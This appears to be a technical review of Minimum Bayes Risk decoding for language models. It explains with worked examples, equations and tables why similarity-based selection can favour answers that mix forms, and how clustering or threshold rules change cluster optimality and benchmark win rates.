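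Averaging normally makes an estimate more accurate, because errors in different directions cancel. Kamigaito, Deguchi and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Aspects of Bias and Diversity in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, derive how much cancels. Let $\hat{u}$ be the rating that people would give a candidate, $f_j$ its similarity to the $j$-th of $M$ pseudo-references, and $\bar{u}$ the average of those similarities. Then

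$$(\hat{u} - \bar{u})^2 = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} (\hat{u} - f_j)^2}_{\text{bias}} \;-\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} (\bar{u} - f_j)^2}_{\text{diversity}}$$

Bias is the average squared error of a single comparison, and diversity is how much the comparisons vary. The more they vary, the more of their error cancels in the average.

Suppose people would rate an email 0.70 and the mixed answer 0.30. For the email, bias is 0.066 and diversity 0.034, so about half of the error cancels and its average is 0.18 too low. The mixed answer scores 0.60 in every comparison, so its diversity is zero. Averaging can't correct an error that all the comparisons share, so its average is 0.30 too high. Zero diversity doesn't by itself mean that an answer is bad, since a good answer that suited every pseudo-reference equally would have it too.

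### A general condition for two forms

Now take a large sample with two forms, in which mixed answers are too rare to affect the averages. Let $w$ be the similarity within a form, $c$ the similarity across forms, and $m$ the similarity between a mixed answer and either form. If the larger form has share $p$, a candidate of that form averages $pw + (1-p)c$. A candidate of the smaller form averages less, as long as $w$ is greater than $c$. The mixed answer therefore wins when

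$$m > p\,w + (1 - p)\,c, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad p < \frac{m - c}{w - c}$$

The fraction on the right places the mixed answer's similarity on a scale from 0 (the cross-form value) to 1 (the within-form value). It is 0.75 in the router example, so the mixed answer is selected until one form makes up three quarters of the samples. The result depends on how highly the metric scores a mixture, so a wide gap between $w$ and $c$ doesn't by itself rule out a mixed answer.

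A half-and-half answer can win outright only if the metric gives it more than half credit, meaning that $m$ is above the midpoint between $w$ and $c$. If $m$ is exactly at the midpoint, the answer can at best tie, and only when the two forms are equally common.

When one form dominates the samples, MBR seldom selects a mixed answer. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten language models from the GPT, Claude and Qwen families on 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous. The models typically gave an answer in over 95% of cases, and even those that asked clarifying questions most often did so in only about 5% of their responses to ambiguous questions. With $p$ at 0.95 and the same $w$ and $c$, a mixed answer would need a similarity of 0.68, almost as high as the similarity between two direct answers. These rates are averages over many questions, so the samples for a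 single question could be more evenly divided, and newer models may ask more often. But if almost all the samples are direct answers, MBR will return a direct answer even when the user needed a clarifying question.

Drawing more samples doesn't remove the problem. *Theoretical Guarantees for Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proves an upper limit on how far MBR falls short of the ideal choice. Under the paper's assumptions, the part of this limit due to sampling shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so halving it takes four times as many. If the utility is faulty, the limit also contains a term that extra samples don't reduce.

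Drawing more samples can make a bad choice more likely, because when the condition above holds, MBR selects a mixed answer even if it appears only once. If 2% of a model's outputs are mixed, a set of 30 samples contains at least one mixed answer 45% of the time, and a set of 100 does so 87% of the time.

### The same effect with numbers

Eikema and colleagues also illustrate the problem with a probability distribution on a line. The distribution has two Gaussian (bell-shaped) peaks of different sizes, and the task is to choose the single best number. If the utility is the negative squared error, the expected utility of a number $h$ is

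$$\mathbb{E}\big[-(h - Y)^2\big] = -\big(h - \mathbb{E}[Y]\big)^2 - \mathrm{Var}(Y)$$

The variance doesn't depend on $h$, so the best choice is the mean, even if it lies between the peaks, where there are hardly any samples. For instance, if 40% of the samples lie near 0 and 60% near 10, the mean is about 6. Bishop (1994), in *Mixture density networks*, points out that the average of several correct values need not be correct, and uses the joint angles of a robot arm as one of his test problems. An arm can often reach the same point with its elbow bent either way, but averaging the two sets of joint angles may make it miss.

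If the utility is a radial kernel with a small enough width, the best choice in the example moves to the larger peak. Such a kernel, for example $\exp(-(h-Y)^2/\sigma^2)$ with width $\sigma$, scores nearby numbers close to 1 and distant ones close to 0, so samples around the other peak barely count. With peaks at 0 and 10, a width of 2 selects 10 and a width of 20 selects about 6.1. *New Insights into Learning with Correntropy Based Regression* (Feng, 2020) analyses the same function in regression and shows that the result moves towards the mean as the width grows and towards the highest peak as it shrinks.

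Text metrics can behave either way. Bertsch and colleagues note that MBR's average has the same formula as a kernel density estimate, which smooths a set of samples into a continuous distribution. On this view, MBR searches for the highest point of a smoothed distribution over features of the text. If similarity falls slowly as texts differ more, the smoothing can merge two forms into one peak between them. Making similarity fall more steeply has the same effect as narrowing the kernel. In the six-candidate example, raising each value to the fifth power turns 0.70, 0.60 and 0.30 into 0.168, 0.078 and 0.002, and an email then wins, 0.084 to 0.078.

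Cosine similarity behaves like squared error. For vectors of length 1, $-\|\mathbf{a} - \mathbf{b}\|^2 = 2\,\mathbf{a}^\top\mathbf{b} - 2$, so ranking by cosine is the same as ranking by squared distance. If $\boldsymbol{\alpha}(y)$ is the embedding of text $y$ and the utility is an inner product, the average can move inside:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \boldsymbol{\alpha}(h)^\top \boldsymbol{\alpha}\big(y^{(n)}\big) = \boldsymbol{\alpha}(h)^\top \bar{\boldsymbol{\alpha}}$$

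where $\bar{\boldsymbol{\alpha}}$ is the mean embedding of the samples. MBR with cosine similarity therefore returns the candidate whose embedding points most nearly in the direction of the mean. It also gives mixtures more than half credit. If two embeddings have a cosine of 0.30, a vector halfway between them has a cosine of 0.81 with each, well above 0.65, the midpoint between 0.30 and 1. Whether an answer that mixes two forms really has an embedding halfway between them depends on the embedding model.

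COMET behaves much like an inner product in practice, although it isn't one. To save time, Vamvas and Sennrich (2024), in *Linear-time Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding with Reference Aggregation*, averaged the embeddings of 1,024 pseudo-references and scored each candidate once against that average. This made the scoring about 20 times faster. Over four translation directions, the resulting translations scored 74.7 on BLEURT, compared with 74.9 for full MBR and 73.2 for beam search, a standard search for high-probability outputs. Maximising average similarity is thus close to maximising similarity to an average text, at least in translation. The shortcut doesn't work for BLEURT, which has no separate embeddings to average. BLEURT still selected the mixed answer in the router case, so the problem isn't limited to metrics that compare embeddings.

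### The right form, but not the best text in it

If no sample mixes the forms, MBR must choose a text in one form, but it may choose one that leans towards the others. In the example with peaks at 0 and 10, it would return the sample nearest to 6, which is at the lower edge of the group around 10.

The dataset that Eikema and colleagues built contains real cases, all selected with BERTScore. One prompt asks for the prime factorisation of 22. Among the one-sentence answers, the one most similar to the rest gives only the factorisation, 2 × 11. MBR over answers of all forms selects a sentence that adds that 22 is therefore not a prime number. The extra clause probably makes it more similar to the paragraphs, lists and tables in the sample, which have room for explanation.

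In another case, a speaker complains that relatives have come to stay without warning. The most typical angry reply uses the phrases "totally disrespectful" and "I'm furious!", while MBR selects a milder one that begins "I'm actually really frustrated by this." In a third case, a conversation about a break-up, the most typical sad reply offers only sympathy, while MBR selects one that also gives advice about communicating openly. In each case the selected text has the right form but is a less clear example of it. The researchers chose these illustrations, so they don't show how common the pattern is.

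This failure usually does less harm than a mixed answer. When someone can't meet because they are having dinner with friends, MBR selects "Sure, we can reschedule for another time then." The most typical reply that makes a commitment is "Sure, maybe another time then. Let's catch up soon." Few people would object to either. The "best" answer here is the one closest to other texts of the same form according to BERTScore, so any faults in BERTScore also affect the comparison. The measured failure rates mostly concern this milder failure, because the researchers prompted the model for one form at a time.

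### When a compromise is the right answer

Sometimes an answer that lies between two groups is better than either. Eikema and colleagues accept this, and give the example of a reply saying that the answer could be either A or B. Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, trained a model to produce such replies. In one of their examples, a passage about the rulers of Silesia is followed by the question "What other state ruled it?" This could refer to the state that ruled before Bohemia, the one that ruled after it, or the one that ruled in the 14th century. Their model lists each interpretation with its answer, and it covered more of the valid answers than the baselines.

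Tomov, Fuchsgruber and Günnemann (2026), in *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty*, provide the strongest evidence for combining answers. They turn each sampled answer into a set of items and build a new set from every item that appears in at least half of the samples. If one sample names only the Pacific as an ocean bordering the USA and another names both the Pacific and the Atlantic, the combined set can contain both. On a set of questions with several correct answers, Gemma 3 4B averaged 0.84 wrong or missing items with the best single sample and 0.73 with the combined answer. The gains over other decoding methods were largest when the samples varied most, which is also when MBR is most likely to pick an answer between two forms.

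But these results don't carry over directly to MBR on whole texts. The method of Tomov and colleagues builds a new answer, while MBR has to return one of its samples. In their translation experiment, the ideal output was the mean embedding, which may not match the embedding of any actual text. MBR with cosine similarity already selects the sample nearest to that mean, so the advantage disappears once the system has to return a sampled text. Combining samples can also fail to produce an answer. If three samples name the Pacific, the Atlantic and the Indian Ocean, no ocean appears in at least half of them, so the combined answer is empty. The researchers consider this a useful way for the model to abstain.

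Facts are also easier to combine than forms. Two oceans can both border a country, but a reply that offers to book the venue and also tells the other person to book it leaves it unclear who will. Saparina and Lapata describe a similar limit in database queries. In a request for "horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget", the budget may apply to both genres or only to thrillers, and each reading needs a different query. Their model can list both queries, but it labels them as alternatives. The mixed router answer also offers alternatives, but the prompt had ruled that out. The similarity scores compare texts only with one another, so the average doesn't measure whether the request allows a mixture. MBR therefore can't select only the mixtures that are good answers.

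In making this criticism, Eikema and colleagues also assume that a speaker first chooses a form, consciously or not, and then finds the words, so a good text should be the best version of some form. But people often do more than one thing in a single turn, such as sympathising and then asking a question, and such a reply isn't a failed attempt at either. Anyone who rejects the assumption can accept the arithmetic and still see nothing wrong with many of the texts that MBR selects.

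In the router case, the prompt requires a single form, so the criticism doesn't depend on the assumption. But someone still has to decide which form to use. The researchers' modified version of MBR returns an email, the more common form among the candidates, but a customer with deadlines that day might have needed the troubleshooting steps more.

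## How often is the selected answer not the best of its own form?

The router prompt is a single case. To measure how often MBR selects a text that is not the best of its own form, Eikema and colleagues built a dataset in which every set of candidates contains several forms in equal numbers. The best text of a form is the one most similar to the others of that form, according to the metric used for selection. The selected text was the best of its own form in 36% of cases with BERTScore and 48% with BLEURT.

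### A test with equal shares of each form

For dialogue acts and emotions, the researchers took 1,000 conversations each from DailyDialog, a corpus of everyday English conversations, and cut each off at a random point. For layout, they took 1,000 instructions from Alpaca, a dataset for training models to follow instructions. They asked OLMo 2, an open language model with 13 billion parameters, for one form at a time. For example, the emotion prompt describes each emotion, gives five sample lines for it, and asks for one plausible reply that expresses a particular emotion, such as anger.

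The model generated 25 texts for each prompt. This gives 100 texts per context for the four dialogue acts, 150 for the six emotions and 100 for the four layouts, or 350,000 in all. The researchers treat each set as if it came from one model that is equally likely to produce any of the forms.

Their main measure is cluster optimality. For an input $x_i$, let $\hat{y}_i$ be the text that MBR selects from the whole set, and let $s$ be its form. Let $\hat{y}_i^{(s)}$ be the text that MBR would select if the set contained only texts of that form:

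$$\hat{y}_i = \underset{h}{\arg\max}\ \mathbb{E}_{P(Y \mid x_i)}\big[u(h, Y)\big], \qquad \hat{y}_i^{(s)} = \underset{h}{\arg\max}\ \mathbb{E}_{P(Y \mid x_i,\, s)}\big[u(h, Y)\big]$$

Cluster optimality is the share of the test set $\mathcal{D}$ in which the two are the same text:

$$\mathrm{CO} = \frac{\text{number of inputs in } \mathcal{D} \text{ for which } \hat{y}_i = \hat{y}_i^{(s)}}{\text{number of inputs in } \mathcal{D}}$$

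The first choice maximises $\mu$, the average over all samples, and the second maximises $W$, the average over samples of the same form.

The second measure compares whole rankings. It takes the $n$ texts of one form, ranks them by $\mu$ and again by $W$, and computes Spearman's rank correlation,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_{j} d_j^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

where $d_j$ is the difference between the two ranks of text $j$. The correlation is 1 if the order is the same and around 0 if the rankings are unrelated. The reported figure is the average over the test set.

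| Measure | Metric | Dialogue act | Emotion | Layout | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster optimality | BERTScore | 37% | 33% | 39% | 36.3% |
| Cluster optimality | BLEURT | 41% | 51% | 53% | 48.3% |
| Rank correlation | BERTScore | 0.081 | 0.084 | 0.080 | 0.082 |
| Rank correlation | BLEURT | 0.144 | 0.155 | 0.123 | 0.141 |

A text picked at random has a 1 in 25 chance of being the best of its form, so the two metrics pick the best text about 9 and 12 times as often as chance would. The true chance level may be a little higher, because picking any copy of the best text could count as a match if several of the 25 are identical. Duplicates seem likely when a model has to factorise 22 in one sentence.

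All six cluster-optimality figures for the separate forms are whole percentages, which suggests that they come from the 100 contexts of each type that the researchers set aside for testing rather than all 1,000. If so, each has a margin of error of about ten points either way, and the differences between dialogue acts, emotions and layouts are mostly too small to interpret. BLEURT's average lead of 12 points over BERTScore is probably real, but its average of 48.3% is too close to half to show that BLEURT fails more often than it succeeds.

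### Agreement at the top but not below it

A cluster optimality of 36% or 48% is compatible with a rank correlation near zero. With 25 texts, agreeing on first place adds only about 0.12 to the correlation if the other 24 ranks are unrelated. If the rankings agreed on first place in 36% of cases and on nothing else, the average correlation would be about 0.04, and at 48% it would be about 0.05. The reported correlations are somewhat higher.

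The pattern is still odd, because if $\mu$ and $W$ were two noisy measurements of the same quality, with normally distributed errors, correlations of 0.08 and 0.14 would produce the same first choice in only about 5% to 7% of cases. The two rankings must therefore agree much more at the top than further down. This may be because a plainly worded text with the most common content beats the rest in almost any comparison, while the other texts have averages so close that small differences in their similarity to other forms reorder them. This explanation is incomplete, however, because the same reasoning suggests that a garbled text should come last in both rankings, which would raise the correlation.

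MBR selects only the top-ranked sample, so cluster optimality is the more relevant measure for it. The weak correlation matters more for training methods that use average similarity as a reward, because they use every sample's score.

### How much worse is the selected text?

Cluster optimality counts any mismatch as a failure, whether the selected text was the second most typical of its form or the least. The paper's examples suggest that many failures are mild.

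For an instruction to explain the theory of gravity, MBR selects a two-point list covering Newton's force, which weakens with the square of the distance, and Einstein's curved spacetime. The most typical list has more points, including orbital mechanics and the equivalence principle. It looks more like a list, but the selected answer is also a list and goes straight to the main contrast between the two theories. Many readers would be happy with either.

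The milder reply to the unannounced relatives also looks better when compared with the prompt that produced it. The reply describes the speaker as "really frustrated" and the situation as "not fair", and the prompt's sample lines for anger include "I'm so frustrated with this situation!" and "This is so unfair!" By that standard the reply clearly expresses anger, although "I'm furious!" expresses it more strongly. Where the prompt required a commitment, the selected reply, "we can reschedule", is if anything firmer than "maybe another time".

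No one rated the selected texts against the most typical ones, so the experiment can't show how often a reader would notice a difference. It also tested only two metrics, and the results may not hold for others, such as COMET or cosine similarity between sentence embeddings.

Twenty-five samples also give only a rough idea of which text is the most typical. If the researchers had scored the same 25 lists against 25 new ones, a different list might have come first, even with no other forms involved. The paper has no control for this, so some unknown part of the gap between 48% and 100% may come from sampling noise rather than the influence of other forms.

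### Do real models vary this much in form?

This is a hard test because the forms have equal shares, so the other forms together outweigh the candidate's own in the average. Eikema and colleagues acknowledge that a real model might give most of its probability to one dialogue act, such as informing, even where people would vary more.

People's replies in conversation vary a lot. *What Comes Next?* (Giulianelli, Baan and colleagues, 2023) collected datasets with at least five human texts for each input and measured how much those texts differed in wording, grammar and meaning. The differences were small for translation and text simplification and largest for dialogue, which the researchers attribute to the many things a speaker may plausibly want to do next. Part of the variety in dialogue may come from how the data was collected, since the same person often wrote several replies to one conversation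 and could make them different on purpose.

Giulianelli and colleagues then drew ten samples per input from a model for each task. The translation model varied too little. Ten human translators rendered "reacted cautiously" into German in six ways, while all ten samples used the same phrase. DialoGPT, a chatbot model, varied too much. When one speaker says they have to take a business call, the human replies all give permission in a few words, but the model mostly produced longer statements, such as "You don't need a business call. You need a friend." The researchers link such cases to the model choosing the wrong dialogue act, or too many different ones. The equal-shares dataset imitates this kind of spread, but DialoGPT is a small model that predates current chatbots.

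Samples from newer models are much more alike. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) followed the open model Olmo 3 through post-training, the stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. The study drew 16 samples per prompt on 15 tasks and estimated how many effectively different answers each set contained. This number is 1 if all the samples are identical and 16 if they have nothing in common. It fell from about 3.4 before post-training to about 1.8 after it, and from 6.9 to about 2.6 for creative writing. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) finds that answers are already much alike after the first stage of post-training, in which a model learns from example responses.

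Both papers, though, measure variety by the similarity between whole texts, which captures form poorly. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), eight people rated 90 pairs of responses for similarity of form and, separately, of meaning. The correlation between embedding similarity and the form ratings was only 0.14, which was not statistically significant. Simply checking whether both responses or neither used a list gave a correlation of 0.59. So embedding-based variety could fall while responses still vary widely in form.

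The same paper also counts features of form directly. The researchers gave 279 open-ended prompts, stripped of any formatting instructions, to 18 models and kept at least 30 responses per model for each prompt. In about 7% of pairs of responses from the same model to the same prompt, one response used a list and the other did not. The figures for headers and for bold or italic text were 8% and 7%. In the layout data of Eikema and colleagues, where a quarter of the texts are lists, exactly one of two randomly chosen texts would be a list 37.5% of the time.

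How much the 7% affects MBR depends on how the differences are spread over prompts. If every prompt had the same split, about 96 of every 100 responses would agree on whether to use a list. The minority form would then have only a twenty-fourth of the majority's influence on a candidate's average score, too little to change many selections. But the figure would also be 7% if one prompt in seven divided the responses evenly and the others never varied. On the divided prompts, the other form would have as much influence as the candidate's own. Qiu and colleagues report only the average across prompts, so either is possible.

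Their models are mostly small or inexpensive, and larger models may behave differently. But models have become more consistent with themselves. Between 2024 and 2026, variation within a model changed significantly on 22 textual features, and it fell on 17 of them.

Models differ in how they format responses. When two responses came from different models, only one of them used a list in 16% of pairs, and only one used headers in 40%. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a classifier given only the formatting marks identified which chat model wrote a response 73% of the time. Pooling samples from several models before applying MBR would therefore give a developer a more even mix of layouts than sampling from a single model.

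Direct counts of dialogue acts or emotions in repeated samples from recent models are harder to find. The low rate of clarifying questions in Su and Cardie's tests suggests that one act often dominates. Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, found a similar pattern in replies to people in distress. They identified ten tactics, such as paraphrasing the problem, giving advice and asking a question. One template, a fixed order of tactics with some optional parts, matched 83% to 90% of the replies by language models. In their first study, three models paraphrased the problem in at least 97% of replies but asked a question in at most 11%. Replies by people followed the template less often. *QUDsim* (2025) finds that models reuse the same structure in obituaries for different people, while human writers vary it more.

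These two papers compare replies to different prompts, so they show habits, not how much samples for one prompt vary. The replies to people in distress also raise a problem for the dataset's categories. Each reply used about five different tactics on average, whether a person or a model wrote it, so a set of samples in which each text performs exactly one act is simpler than real conversation.

### Tasks where choosing by similarity helps

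Choosing the most typical sample improves the output in several tasks. Eikema and colleagues cite Suzgun, Melas-Kyriazi and Jurafsky (2023), who successfully used MBR with BERTScore for summarisation, data-to-text generation, style transfer and image captioning. Eikema and colleagues point out that these tasks allow a fairly narrow range of outputs. A photograph's caption, for instance, is nearly always a short description.

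More recent results on summaries are mixed. In *Enhancing Factuality through Consensus and Consistency in Summarization*, Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues (2026) scored each of 16 candidate summaries by its average utility against 64 pseudo-references. The utility measures whether one summary supports the claims of another, so it isn't an ordinary similarity metric. On a set of news articles, choosing by this average alone raised a separate factual-accuracy score from 39 to 47 when the candidates were random samples, but lowered it from 68 to 61 when they came from a form of beam search. Human raters preferred summaries from the full system, which also checks each candidate against the article.

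General instructions are a more demanding test because they often leave the form of the answer open. In *Better Instruction-Following Through Minimum Bayes Risk*, Wu, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) applied MBR to five Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, using 30 samples per prompt. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model compares each answer with one by GPT-4, BERTScore raised the win rate over greedy decoding for all five models, by an average of 1.5 percentage points. On MT-Bench, which scores answers from 1 to 10, the average gain was 0.08, and two of the five models scored slightly lower. The lexical metric ROUGE did about as well, with gains of 1.3 points on AlpacaEval and 0.11 on MT-Bench. Cosine similarity between text embeddings lowered the AlpacaEval win rate by 1.4 points.

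These gains are compatible with the low cluster optimality, because a text can be better than the greedy output without being the best of its form. Wu and colleagues also used an easier setting, sampling at a temperature of 0.3. This keeps a model close to its most probable words, so the 30 candidates probably differed in form less often than they would at the temperature of 1.0 that Qiu and colleagues used.

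## Can the selection rule be made to respect form?

A modified version of MBR returns the best text of a single form much more often than plain MBR does. Eikema and colleagues propose three modifications, and with BERTScore the most successful one raises cluster optimality from 36% to 75%. The evidence that this would give people better answers is much weaker.

### Ignoring distant samples

The simplest modification is a cut-off. A comparison counts only if the similarity reaches a threshold $\tau$, and otherwise it adds nothing to the candidate's score:

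$$u_{\text{cut}}(h, y) = \begin{cases} u(h, y) & \text{if } u(h, y) \ge \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In the six-candidate router example, two texts of the same form had a similarity of 0.70, a list and an email 0.30, and the mixed answer 0.60 with any other text. A threshold of 0.65 keeps only the comparisons within a form:

| Candidate | Comparisons that count | Average over all five | Average under plain MBR |
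|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction list | 1 × 0.70 | 0.14 | 0.44 |
| Email | 2 × 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| Mixed answer | none | 0 | 0.60 |

An email now wins with 0.28, and the mixed answer comes last. But the result depends on the threshold. At 0.55, the mixed answer keeps all its comparisons and still averages 0.60, while an email loses its comparisons with the lists and drops to 0.40. The mixed answer's lead grows from 0.08 to 0.20, so a threshold that is too low makes the problem worse. In a large sample with two forms, the mixed answer then wins until one form makes up 86% of the samples, instead of 75%. Above 0.70, no comparisons count and all the candidates tie at zero.

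Counting rejected comparisons as zero also matters. If the rule left them out of the average, the lists and the emails would tie at 0.70, and group size would no longer matter. Eikema and colleagues tried leaving them out, setting them to −1 and setting them to 0, and 0 worked best. They tested 50 thresholds on their dataset of deliberately varied forms and chose 0.918 for BERTScore and 0.512 for BLEURT.

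Using one threshold per metric for all prompts is a serious limitation. The threshold has to lie above the similarity of mixed answers and below that of texts with the same form, but both similarities vary with the prompt. Two angry replies that complain about different things may fall below the threshold, and a question and a statement with nearly the same words may stay above it.

### Sorting the samples by form

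The other two modifications use a separate embedding model to detect form. Eikema and colleagues start from a general sentence-embedding model, all-mpnet-base-v2, and fine-tune it on triplets of texts from their dataset. Each triplet has an anchor $a$, a text $p$ of the same form and a text $n$ of a different form. If $\phi$ is the embedding and $d$ a distance, the standard loss for such triplets is

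$$\mathcal{L} = \max\big(0,\ d(\phi(a), \phi(p)) - d(\phi(a), \phi(n)) + \epsilon\big)$$

The loss is zero once $n$, the text of the other form, is farther from the anchor than $p$, the text of the same form, by at least the margin $\epsilon$. Until then, training pulls $p$ closer to the anchor and pushes $n$ away. The labels come from the prompts, so a reply counts as angry if its prompt asked for an angry one. Training used 800 of the 1,000 contexts for each type of form. A single model trained on dialogue acts, emotions and layouts together did better than separate models for each.

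The clustering method uses this embedding to divide the samples into groups and then applies MBR within the largest group, $C^\star$:

$$\hat{y} = \underset{h \in C^\star}{\arg\max}\ \frac{1}{|C^\star|}\sum_{y \in C^\star} u(h, y)$$

The algorithm, k-means, assigns each text to the group whose mean embedding is nearest. It tries two to six groups and keeps the number that separates the texts best. If no division separates them well enough, it treats all the samples as one group, which is plain MBR.

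In the router example, the largest group is the three emails. The method can tolerate some sorting errors. If the mixed answer is grouped with the emails, each email averages 0.67 within that group and the mixed answer only 0.60, so the method still selects an email. Clustering also corrects the milder failure in the earlier example with emails A and B, where it selects A because comparisons with lists no longer count.

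The third modification doesn't divide the samples. It multiplies each similarity by how close the two texts are in form:

$$u_{\text{emb}}(h, y) = u(h, y)\cdot \cos\big(\phi(h), \phi(y)\big)$$

The researchers first rescale the cosine to run from 0 to 1. Suppose it is 0.95 for two texts of the same form, 0.10 for a list and an email, and 0.50 for the mixed answer and any other text. An email then averages 0.34 and the mixed answer 0.30. But if the 0.50 were 0.60, the mixed answer would win by 0.36 to 0.35. Setting cosines below a threshold to zero prevents this in the example and considerably improved cluster optimality in the experiments.

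Each prompt used to produce the training data specified one form, so the data has few if any deliberate mixtures. It is therefore uncertain where the embedding places an answer that mixes forms. In the real router case, the version with the cosine did return an email, but that result comes from a single prompt.

### How much the choice improves

Adding the reported gains to the scores of plain MBR gives these averages over the three types of form:

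| Selection rule | Cluster optimality, BERTScore | Cluster optimality, BLEURT | Rank correlation, BERTScore | Rank correlation, BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain MBR | 36% | 48% | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Cut-off | 48% | 54% | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Clustering | 74% | 76% | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Weighting by form | 75% | 78% | 0.44 | 0.43 |

Clustering and weighting by form do about equally well, and both do far better than the cut-off, which leaves BLEURT's rank correlation almost unchanged. One would expect this if the metrics separate forms poorly, because the cut-off uses only the metric's own scores.

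Layout was the easiest type, with cluster optimality of up to 98%. Lists and tables have visible marks, whereas anger and disgust can sound much the same. The average over the three types stayed below 80%, so dialogue act and emotion must have averaged in the 60s.

These gains don't show that the selected texts are better. If clustering reproduced the labels exactly, cluster optimality would be 100% by definition, whatever the quality of the texts. The measure therefore mainly reflects how well the embedding recovers the labels, and the embedding was trained on the same kinds of labels and prompts. Within each form, the rule still uses BERTScore or BLEURT to choose the best text.

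### Changing the metric itself

A single metric that responds to both content and form would be a more direct solution, and Eikema and colleagues tried to make one. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, the network inside their BERTScore, with the same kind of triplet loss, and they trained BLEURT to give any two texts of different forms a score of 0 or −1. The resulting metrics performed poorly at every setting they tried, though they give no figures or explanation.

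BERTScore may have had difficulty because the triplet loss acts on an embedding of the whole text, while BERTScore matches individual tokens, so training can separate the whole-text embeddings and still damage the token vectors. BLEURT had to learn a sudden drop to zero for pairs that may share most of their words, which conflicts with what its earlier training rewarded. The network behind the separate embedding did learn form, so the difficulty seems to be combining form and content in one score.

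Other changes to the MBR formula don't involve form. *Noisy-Channel Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) splits the score of each comparison into four terms: how well the candidate matches the pseudo-reference, how well the pseudo-reference matches the candidate, and a prior weight for each of the two texts. A developer can strengthen or weaken each term. The split makes sense for a metric like BLEU, whose score changes when the two texts swap places.

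All four terms come from the same table of similarities, so if the metric fails to distinguish two forms, every term will too. For example, the prior weight of a pseudo-reference grows with its total similarity to the candidates. Doubling the exponent on this term, to the highest value in the paper, still leaves the mixed answer ranked first in the router example. Sakai and colleagues tested translation, summarisation and image captioning, where form varies little. The improvements can be very small. Weights chosen on one year's English–German data raised chrF on the next year's from 50.05 to 50.18.

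### Do the answers get better?

To test whether the three modifications improve ordinary answers, Eikema and colleagues applied them to AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, two sets of general instructions without labels for form. They drew 30 samples per prompt from OLMo 2, used BERTScore as the metric, and kept the thresholds and embedding from the earlier experiments. A language model called Prometheus compared each selected answer with one from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, on AlpacaEval and with one from GPT-4o on MT-Bench.

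| Test | Plain MBR | Cut-off | Clustering | Weighting by form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 96.5% | 96.1% | 97.0% | 96.1% |
| MT-Bench, single turn | 76.3% | 90.0% | 80.0% | 78.8% |
| MT-Bench, both turns | 71.3% | 70.0% | 72.5% | 74.4% |

Plain MBR already wins 96.5% of the comparisons on AlpacaEval, which leaves little room to measure improvement. On MT-Bench, the cut-off brings by far the largest improvement, although it did least for cluster optimality. It also does slightly worse than plain MBR on the other two tests. If better handling of form were the main cause of the gains, the methods should rank in roughly the reverse order.

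MT-Bench has only 80 questions of two turns each (*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, 2023), so a rise from 76.3% to 90.0% means 11 more wins, 72 instead of 61. Clustering added three wins and weighting by form added two.

The gain of 11 questions could still be a real improvement. Plain MBR lost 19 questions, so the cut-off turned at most 19 losses into wins, in which case it also turned eight wins into losses. If each change were equally likely to go either way, an imbalance at least that large would occur about 5% of the time. If the cut-off instead turned 11 losses into wins and no wins into losses, the figure would be 0.1%. Taken alone, the result is therefore between borderline and convincing. But it is also the largest of nine comparisons with plain MBR, which makes it more likely to be partly due to luck.

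The results for both turns give more reason for doubt. Each figure is the average of the first-turn and second-turn win rates. If the first-turn answers were the same as in the single-turn test, subtraction gives second-turn wins of 53 out of 80 for plain MBR, 40 for the cut-off, 52 for clustering and 56 for weighting by form. On these numbers, the cut-off won 11 more questions than plain MBR on the first turn and 13 fewer on the second. If the researchers drew new first-turn samples, the cut-off either did worse on the second turn or did not repeat its 90% win rate on the first.

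Eikema and colleagues suggest that gains shrink in longer conversations because the context leaves fewer plausible forms. That would bring the cut-off closer to plain MBR, but it doesn't explain why it would do worse. They also tested whether the gains were larger on prompts where the samples varied more in form, as measured by their embedding, and found no clear trend. This was the most direct check on whether form explains the gains, but with so few questions it could have missed a moderate effect.

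The gains may have another source, because the cut-off discards comparisons with all dissimilar texts, including those that differ because they give a different answer. MT-Bench includes mathematics, reasoning and coding, where ignoring distant samples may act like a majority vote. Ontalvilla, Azkune and Ormazabal (2026), in *Agreement in Representation Space for Open-Ended Self-Consistency*, show that clustering can help in this way without any training on form. They group samples with a general-purpose embedding model and return the text nearest the centre of the largest group. Compared with choosing a sample at random, this method improved accuracy by up to 17 percentage points in mathematics and 4 in code generation, but raised the ROUGE score of news summaries by only about one point.

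The same paper neither compares its method with MBR nor tests form, so its results don't show how much of the MT-Bench gain comes from agreement on the answer. Separate win rates for each of MT-Bench's eight subject categories would help, though each category has only ten questions. The verdicts also come from a single automatic judge with its own biases. Even under plain MBR, it rated a 13-billion-parameter model's answers above GPT-4o's on most questions.

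### Scoring replies against a hidden state

All three modifications still compare samples with one another. Daheim and Gurevych (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Generation and Decision-Making Under Ambiguity*, instead score each reply against a list of possible strategies. One of their tasks is tutoring in mathematics, where a student has made a mistake and a good teacher could respond in several ways. The strategies are to focus the student on the next step, to probe their reasoning, to tell them the method or answer, or to say something generic. The right strategy is a hidden state $\omega$, which a classifier estimates from the conversation $x$. The rule selects the reply with the highest expected utility over these states:

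$$y^* = \underset{y}{\arg\max}\ \sum_{\omega \in \Omega} u(y, \omega)\, P(\omega \mid x)$$

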